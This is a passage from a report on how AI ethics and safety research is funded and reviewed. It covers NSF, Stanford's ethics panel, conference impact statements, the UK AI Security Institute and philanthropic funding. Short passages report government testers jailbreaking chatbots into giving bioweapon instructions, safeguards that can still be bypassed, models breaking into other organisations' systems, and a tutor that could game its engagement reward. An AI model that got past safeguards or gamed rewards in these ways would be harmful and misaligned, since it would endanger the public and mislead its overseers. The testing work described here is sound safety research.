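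NSF has since had two chances to add the requirement. In December 2024 it drafted a new edition of its grant guide, the rulebook for applicants. COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities and institutes, commented on the draft in *Response for Comment Request* (2025). It objected to details as small as a duty to put the NSF logo on expensive equipment but did not mention an ethics requirement, so the draft probably didn't contain one. NSF then deferred this edition because of an executive order on federal grants, according to Health Research's *NSF Policy Notice* (2026), and said it would issue supplements in the meantime. The first supplement did implement a neighbouring section of the same Act, which restricts money for universities that have contracts with Confucius Institutes, the Chinese state's language and culture centres.

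In the summer of 2026 NSF proposed to replace the guide. Galen Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, summarises the main changes for a federation of biology societies. They include tighter research security, immediate public access to articles and review by senior officials of funding recommendations. Section 10343 is not among them, though Cobb notes that the draft contains other changes. Comments closed on 24 August. So NSF has probably not put the central requirement into force, more than two years after the deadline.

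NSF and philanthropic partners awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams working on the responsible design of new technologies. Their work resembles the research Congress asked for, but the awards support people who already wanted to do such work and place no requirements on other applicants.

The agency's governing board has moved away from asking about harm. In a survey reported by the National Science Board (2025), 61 percent of NSF staff who responded gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, and 5 percent did the reverse. Only 53 percent thought it was clear how to assess broader impacts. The board proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits". A clearer name may help reviewers, but this one mentions only benefits, which is the focus Briggle criticized.

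### One proposal's passage through Stanford's review

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that began in 2020, to consider the later effects of research; they describe it in *ESR* (2021). University ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under US government rules they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A project that trains an AI model on existing data may involve no human subjects, so many boards decline to examine it, whatever people might later do with the model.

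Researchers applying for a grant from Stanford's AI institute include a statement of at least a page. The first part describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second part gives principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project's design follows them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

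The institute judges the science first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to the ethics panel. At least two academics from different fields read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then discusses the most worrying cases and either clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond. The institute releases no money until the review is finished. It keeps the final decision, so the panel can recommend against a grant but can't veto it.

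One of the first proposals came from six academics in computer science, education and psychology, who wanted to build new AI tutors and test them online and in schools. They said in their statement that the tutors would make teachers more effective and would work alone only where no human was available. The panel asked what in the design would make the tutors more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. It also asked whether the data would come from a wide range of pupils and how the team would recruit them.

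Its third concern was that if the researchers trained a tutor by rewarding it for keeping pupils engaged over the long term, the tutor could score well by concentrating on pupils who were likely to stay anyway. It would then neglect those most likely to drop out, who are more often from poor families.

On jobs, the researchers cited evidence that AI was less likely to displace teachers than other workers, and committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room. On data, they put a specialist in inclusive education in charge and promised to test whether the tutor worked for different groups. On the dropouts, they replied that their research was meant to answer that question, and promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers and approved the proposal.

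The promise about teachers is the strongest because it limits what the team can build and an outsider could check it. The promise about dropouts is the weakest because the panel had described precisely how the system could go wrong, and the team offered only to consult people, without changing what the tutor would be rewarded for. Perhaps nobody could have offered more at that stage, since the team had not yet built anything.

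In another case the panel accepted a weaker commitment. A team developing a way to sense stress at work had said only that it would take privacy seriously. The panel sent the statement back, and the team eventually promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper it published, though an employer who copied the sensor could still leave those features out.

### What the first year's results show

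The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small grants, at least one panel member raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and 23 of the 35 replied. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though 37 percent of those the panel had cleared at once would do so only if required.

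Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, and one of them had reorganised a project on smart buildings around privacy. Six were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape it. Another said the panel's point might have made a difference if the data had not already been collected, so even a review at the grant stage can come too late.

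The people who designed the scheme also evaluated it, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews. They had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey left out the large grants, where the panel had pressed hardest. 73 percent of respondents agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely, so some may have valued it as protection for their reputation.

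By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from its staff and founders to NSF, published by Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80 percent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. People already know most of these problems from AI systems in use, so the review involves little of the speculation that Nordmann objected to.

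The letter also describes a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The staff chose this example themselves, but it shows that a review can sometimes produce guidance for other projects.

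### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, controls publication, which researchers need almost as much as money. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements so that others could compare them by subject, country and type of employer. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of a sample of 300. It found that the statements differed in whether they presented consequences as good or bad, how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. The subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some authors recommended ways to prevent harm.

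Such recommendations were uncommon, judging by the later research reviewed in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025). Computer scientists may mention possible harms, but they rarely discuss how to reduce them. They also tend to focus on harm from technical errors and overlook harm that a system might do when it works as intended. Stanford had found too little about reducing harm in its early statements and changed the form. At NeurIPS, authors wrote the statement after finishing the research, so there was little left to plan.

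In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a question about impact in a checklist, which they presented as a way to encourage good practice on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact. Authors now say whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects, and may answer "No" if they give a reason. The conference also introduced ethics guidelines that year. It accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

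Two papers from late 2026 show how little the checklist can require. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, on a method for statistical tests, answers "No" and explains that the introduction mentions a benefit but the paper addresses no negative effects. That may be reasonable for a statistical method. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought*, on software that picks out objects in images, also answers "No", saying that any effects are indirect and depend on how others use the software. Almost any AI researcher could say the same, including one whose method is well suited to surveillance. These two papers don't show how common such answers are.

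ICML, another leading AI conference, still requires an impact statement, but its template includes a ready-made sentence for routine work: there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make their own software tools, the "Impact Statement" section consists of the template's instructions, with that sentence still in quotation marks.

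Conferences can also send ethically difficult papers to specialists. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes one common arrangement, in which reviewers flag papers for a separate committee that includes experts in fields such as privacy or philosophy. The committee sees only the papers that reviewers flag, so it will miss some that need its attention.

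### When a review changes the research

The best test of whether such flags change research comes from ICLR, a third large AI conference, which publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 1,857 ethics-flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions by hand.

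| What the authors changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the 76 papers improved substantially, with changes such as new safety tests, proper consent and the removal of details that identified people. But many other authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the conference rejected the paper. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so the authors could reasonably hope that reviewers at the next conference would miss it.

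Flags probably achieve more than the 17 percent figure indicates, because it excludes accepted papers, whose authors may have had to satisfy the reviewers, and projects that researchers abandoned. Some flags will also have been mistaken, in which case changing nothing was the right response. For the same reasons, the figure is not comparable with Stanford's 58 percent, which records researchers' opinions. A closer comparison is with the four of 16 Stanford interviewees who could name a change. On that comparison, the advantage of early review appears smaller, although six of the other interviewees had barely started.

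Stanford's review differs from the others most clearly in its timing. The design of a tutor is easy to change before anyone has built it, while an author with a finished paper can easily change only the text. Nishi and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences review ethics at an early stage, and that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit.

Control over money or publication helps only if someone uses it to press a specific point. NSF made social research a condition of SynBERC's grant, which led to years of frustration on both sides. NeurIPS required authors to write impact statements in 2020, but few had to answer questions about them. At Stanford, a reviewer who understood how the tutor would learn described a specific way it could fail, and the researchers had to respond before they could receive their money.

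That kind of attention is hard to provide on a large scale. Stanford's panel has handled about 30 to 40 proposals a year, while NSF receives roughly 40,000. The Stanford group advised NSF to add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels instead of setting up a separate process. NSF could also follow Stanford and review only the proposals it already intends to fund, which would cut the number by about three-quarters.

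Someone also has to check that researchers keep their promises. Katzman and colleagues argue that anticipating harm includes acting on the forecast and then evaluating that action. A team that foresees a harm and prevents it has succeeded, even though its forecast did not come true. Stanford planned to use researchers' annual grant reports to check each project's commitments. Bernstein and colleagues finished their interviews in February 2021, too early to learn whether the tutoring team had tested its system on the pupils most likely to drop out.

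## The UK's AI institute and its research grants

In 2023 the British government hired scientists to look for dangers in models that AI companies were building, whereas Stanford's ethics panel relies on researchers to foresee what their own projects might do. The government acted largely on forecasts about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests models, pays for outside research and advises ministers, but has no legal power over any AI company.

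### From Bletchley to a permanent institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The agenda centred on what frontier models might soon make possible, such as weapons designed with AI's help or systems that escape human control. As the summit closed, Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to evaluate such models, into a permanent institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI, which the release described as extreme but most unlikely.

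In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee thought fears that AI threatened human existence were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation and disinformation. But it also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

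The institute's funding grew under both Conservative and Labour governments. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, and Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. That budget is several times what NIH's genome ethics programme cost in 2021, although the institute mostly does technical testing. Its US counterpart gets about $10 million a year. In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

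### Testing by invitation

The institute's testers try to get AI models to do things their developers trained them to refuse. A reporter watched four testers send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The testers report such failures to the developer so that it can fix them. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

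Companies give the institute access under voluntary agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The technology secretary said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that other governments then asked to learn from the institute's methods.

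By September the arrangement looked much less secure. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

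In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that nobody "reliant on someone else's technology" could take access for granted. A foreign government can shut the institute out with a request to two companies, which makes it a fragile basis for national safety policy, however good its scientists are.

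### The new name and the end of work on bias

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The government said in its press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

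Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, but gave no budget for it. The ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch promise, though the promise doesn't show how much work on bias the institute did.

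Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias, as The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

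In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle made the government's best argument, that the institute's staff are scientists and should not decide what counts as discrimination. But they could measure whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, and leave ministers to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Security testing already divides the work this way, with scientists testing what a model will do and ministers deciding how much risk the country should accept.

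Kyle also told the conference that fraud and violence involving AI were "real, tangible harms, happening right now". The renaming therefore prioritised some present harms from AI over others. Research on loss of control stayed in the remit throughout.

### Grants for society and grants for alignment

The institute's first grant programme was broader than the institute's new name suggests. Ministers announced the systemic safety grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The grants were based on the view that AI's dangers depend partly on the institutions and infrastructure in which people use it. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* said the work should start "before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed". The later call for proposals, the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, also covered current risks.

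Many of the 20 winning projects concern AI that people already use, including work on hospitals, courts, local government, misinformation, privacy and the training of union members. Others study how AI agents behave when they compete or cooperate. None of the project titles in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* mentions bias or discrimination, although a study of courts or local government could easily involve both.

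The second large programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The AI Security Institute justifies the project by pointing to "future models more powerful than any we have today", though it also cites warning signs from small experiments. The 60 winning teams work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the £15 million launch fund exceeded the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had given to such work the year before.

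The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's announcements, including *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and from Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £4 million at first, due to rise to £8.5 million | £15 million at launch, later £27 million |
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
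| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlist | 82 | 101 |
| Projects funded | 20 | 60 |

Twenty systemic grants at the maximum amount would cost £4 million, less than half of what ministers had announced. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 for AI security research.

The two large programmes also differ in who can influence the choice of projects. For the systemic grants, Britain's public research funders ran the review, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, and an expert panel assessed it. The institute then made the final selection.

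The Alignment Project's money comes from a coalition that includes governments, charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Expert reviewers and a board assess the proposals, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Companies whose models the institute tests can therefore help choose the research it supports. They have good reason to want better control methods, but less reason to back a study that might conclude they should not build their next model.

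There is no public evidence that a company blocked or promoted a particular project. OpenAI's support became public on the day the institute announced the winners, so the company may have had no say in the first round.

Neither programme has a guaranteed share of the institute's budget. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. The AI Security Institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A set-aside like the genome project's would have protected the total amount of funding, though not necessarily this scheme.

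The grants have produced few visible results so far. The systemic projects were due to run for 12 months, and the institute's grants page described them as still under way and listed no findings. The alignment awards date only from February 2026. It is too early to say whether either programme has changed how companies build AI or how governments regulate it.

### From test results to government decisions

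The institute's own measurements are easier to assess. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models completed under 9 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50 percent by 2025. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system. The government's technology department, DSIT, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was not meant to recommend policy.

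Ministers get advice from the institute more directly. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser while keeping a role at the institute (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). Her appointment shows influence through people much more clearly than the Arizona centre's count of trainees does, because the office she holds is public knowledge.

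The clearest link to a decision came on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute. Its writers said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain. They also said that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

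Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish draft standards for those talks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter was probably one influence among several. Burnham had also just spoken to the heads of two AI laboratories, and a cyberattack that the government linked to AI had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

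None of this has yet produced a law for frontier AI. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no bill by the end of 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that Narayan promised in October 2026 to amend a cybersecurity bill to deal with loss-of-control risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

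A Commons committee reached a similar conclusion in November. It praised the institute's expertise but called for a separate regulator with legal powers to demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Foresight or a narrow agenda

Supporters can argue that the institute is a rare case of a government preparing in time. It began testing when models could do little damage, so by the time the danger grew it had earlier results for comparison, experienced staff and working relationships with companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A government that started recruiting after those incidents would have been about three years behind.

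The institute's skills have also proved useful for work outside the original forecast. It now works on criminal misuse and on how to contain AI agents that cause harm, and it shares testing methods with Australia under an agreement described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. This work is worthwhile even if the forecast was wrong about human extinction. Britain's existing cybersecurity agency might have built some of the same capacity, but it would have been less likely to study loss of control so early.

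Critics can answer that the forecast led the government to measure some people's problems and not others'. A large scientific body with direct access to the prime minister worked on security risks, while smaller schemes elsewhere dealt with bias. Testing whether a chatbot will help to make a weapon does not help a person whom a biased system has turned down for a job. In 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that AI can reproduce discrimination, and that people often do not know when it has been used in a decision about them or that they can challenge its use. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises the committee's call for an AI bill and a new regulator.

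The critics are right about the agenda, and the institute's launch promise strengthens their case by showing that ministers once thought one body could cover both kinds of risk. Their account of the cause is weaker, because bias left the remit more than a year after Bletchley, when a minister chose to emphasise crime and national security. The institute was founded on fears about the future, but its systemic grants still paid for research on courts, hospitals and workplaces.

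There is also no evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. The government's October 2026 package funded research on other social effects, with £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards, but none of the investments the Treasury listed was specifically for research on discrimination.

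## Philanthropic and company money for AI research on ethics and safety

American AI research never had a set-aside for ethics research like the genome project's. Private donors, and later AI companies, have paid for much of the kind of ethics and safety research that public money covered in genomics. An early round of grants in 2015 totaled about $7 million. By one count, thirteen funders will give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, mostly for work on catastrophic risks. There is good evidence that funders influence which questions researchers study, but less that they change the answers, except where the funder also employs the researcher.

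### From $7 million to more than $1 billion

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Some teams studied how to control machines more capable than people, and others studied autonomous weapons or the effects of AI on jobs. The institute's grants for 2025 came to almost the same amount, $7.08 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

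A second group of donors was more interested in systems already in use. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative began in January 2017 with $27 million, mainly from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center led the research, which covered subjects such as algorithms in criminal courts and the quality of information online.

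Open Philanthropy soon outspent both. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and received a seat on the board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12 percent of all its giving, according to an outside estimate quoted by Longterm Wiki (2026).

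The organisation became Coefficient Giving in 2025, a name meant to reflect its growing number of donors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a likely total of more than $1 billion for 2026. These are higher than the outside estimate would suggest because they include security work and training for new researchers. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It says it is hurrying because its staff think AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, and because they want research groups to be large enough to use the donations they expect from newly rich AI employees.

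AI companies began with small sums. In October 2023 their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million. One round gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down.

In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, launched Humanity AI, which MacArthur describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) presents it as an attempt to reduce developers' influence over the technology.

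The developers' own giving then grew much faster. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) says the money will go to life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience. Part of the $1 billion counts towards an earlier $25 billion commitment, which covers only curing diseases and AI resilience. On 10 June Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for its Economic Futures Research Fund and a separate $150 million fellowship programme (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*).

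### Safety money and ethics money in 2026

These totals cover different things, so comparing them takes some care.

| Funder | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion in 2026 | Commitments for technical safety, security and training, some of them spread over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | About $250 million in 2026 | Manifund's estimate for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people |
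| All 13 funders on Manifund's list, including these two | About $1.85 billion in 2026 | Expected giving, with some money counted twice |
| Humanity AI | $100 million a year on average | Democracy, work, education, the arts and security |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million in 2026 | Unrestricted grants to community groups exploring AI |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million, over no stated period | Research on jobs, incomes and public investment |

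On these figures, the safety funders will give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI gives in an average year. The real gap between safety and ethics funding is probably smaller. Manifund warns that the safety total may count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds a training charity that then makes its own grants. The total also includes $200 million from the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy, a figure based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The ethics figure leaves out Humanity AI members' own technology programmes, as well as government and university funding for research on discrimination and privacy. But Coefficient's commitments alone are ten times Humanity AI's yearly average, so correcting the figures is unlikely to close the gap.

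The individual grants are just as unequal. Humanity AI's first round, in May 2026, divided $8 million among 12 organisations. Most of those named in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* received $500,000, including the AI Now Institute, for research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Humanity AI reserved another $10 million for an open call. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to one new organisation, Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI institute. The cost of the work explains part of the difference. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for expensive computing and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies, and a group studying benefit decisions is less likely to need these.

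"Safety" and "ethics" are also poor guides to whether a grant addresses existential risk or present harms. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes grants for two existing problems: protecting public services from cyberattack and studying how chatbots affect children. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, worries about human extinction, recommended $8 million in 2026 through a track devoted to fairness. Coefficient has offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Anthropic's fund is mostly about unemployment that has not happened yet, which is neither a present harm nor an existential risk. Measuring how much money goes to each would require classifying the grants one by one, and the OpenAI Foundation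 had not published its list of resilience grants by 1 November.

### Who controls the money

NIH puts applications for ethics grants through two rounds of review. Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It can move faster than public agencies. Twelve days after its first conversation about an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million for it. But one organisation supplies more than half of the money on Manifund's list for 2026, so a researcher who doesn't convince its staff has few other places to apply for a large grant.

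Donors can also change their minds. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had earlier admitted that disputes over its process left some applicants without money that its own evaluators had recommended. Public funding is only somewhat more secure, as the recent terminations of NSF awards show.

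The OpenAI Foundation raises a more direct question about independence, because its wealth depends on the company whose products its grantees may study. Its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, is a co-founder of OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports concern among charities about the foundation's independence and accountability. The foundation has also hired from outside OpenAI. Its head of life sciences came from Coefficient, a major funder in a movement that, as Fortune (2026) notes, has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over the future of AI.

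Even donors who keep their distance from AI companies may come to depend on the companies' share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the next large source of money for independent scrutiny is the wealth of the people being scrutinised. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. The danger has a precedent in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund backed AI safety work. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some grantees never received what the fund had promised.

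Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The genome project's share was also 5 percent, but Congress told NIH what to spend it on. Anthropic may use its fund for donations to non-profits or payments to particular groups of people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. It is not required to spend any of the fund on research into AI's harms.

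As a safeguard, Coefficient now gives any shares it receives from new investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This covers the organisation's own holdings but not personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

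### Fellows, think tanks and draft laws

Private money has reached policy by the same routes as public ethics grants, but more quickly. The most disputed route is the placement of fellows in government offices. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies, including in the offices of senators drafting AI rules. Critics cited in the article said that the fellows were drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes, and that one proposed remedy, licences for advanced models, would protect leading companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

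Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. That answers the charge of direct control, but not the charge that the programme changes which experts advise Congress. Congressional offices have little money for technical staff, so they tend to accept a free specialist in whatever subject a donor cares about. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping pay for another set of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Critics of both programmes were objecting to Congress's reliance on outside funders for technical staff.

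Open Philanthropy supported a similar route in Brussels. A grant list it published includes $461,069 to the charity Training for Good for running costs and an EU technology policy fellowship.

Think tanks provide the clearest link between this money and an actual rule. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND defended its role as the kind of expert advice it exists to give. The episode shows that a grant can influence policy quickly, but that the effect may not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

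Other grantees have drafted or promoted laws. Open Philanthropy funds the Center for AI Safety, a research group whose political arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Also in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a separate group, published a model federal law with licences for high-risk AI, but no member of Congress adopted it as written. By May 2025 the centre was appealing publicly for money to stay open.

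The leading AI companies' response to the California bill is evidence that safety donors were not working for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic came to favour it only after amendments, and with reservations. Some companies have since questioned who is behind their critics. In 2025 OpenAI, then in a lawsuit with Musk, sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, asking among other things who paid them. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Several of the groups said he had given them no money and called the subpoenas intimidation.

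### Ochigame's account of "ethical AI"

The best-known attack on company funding came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked within the 2017 initiative as a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group. Ochigame left in 2019 after the lab's director, Joichi Ito, admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted academic AI ethics to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products.

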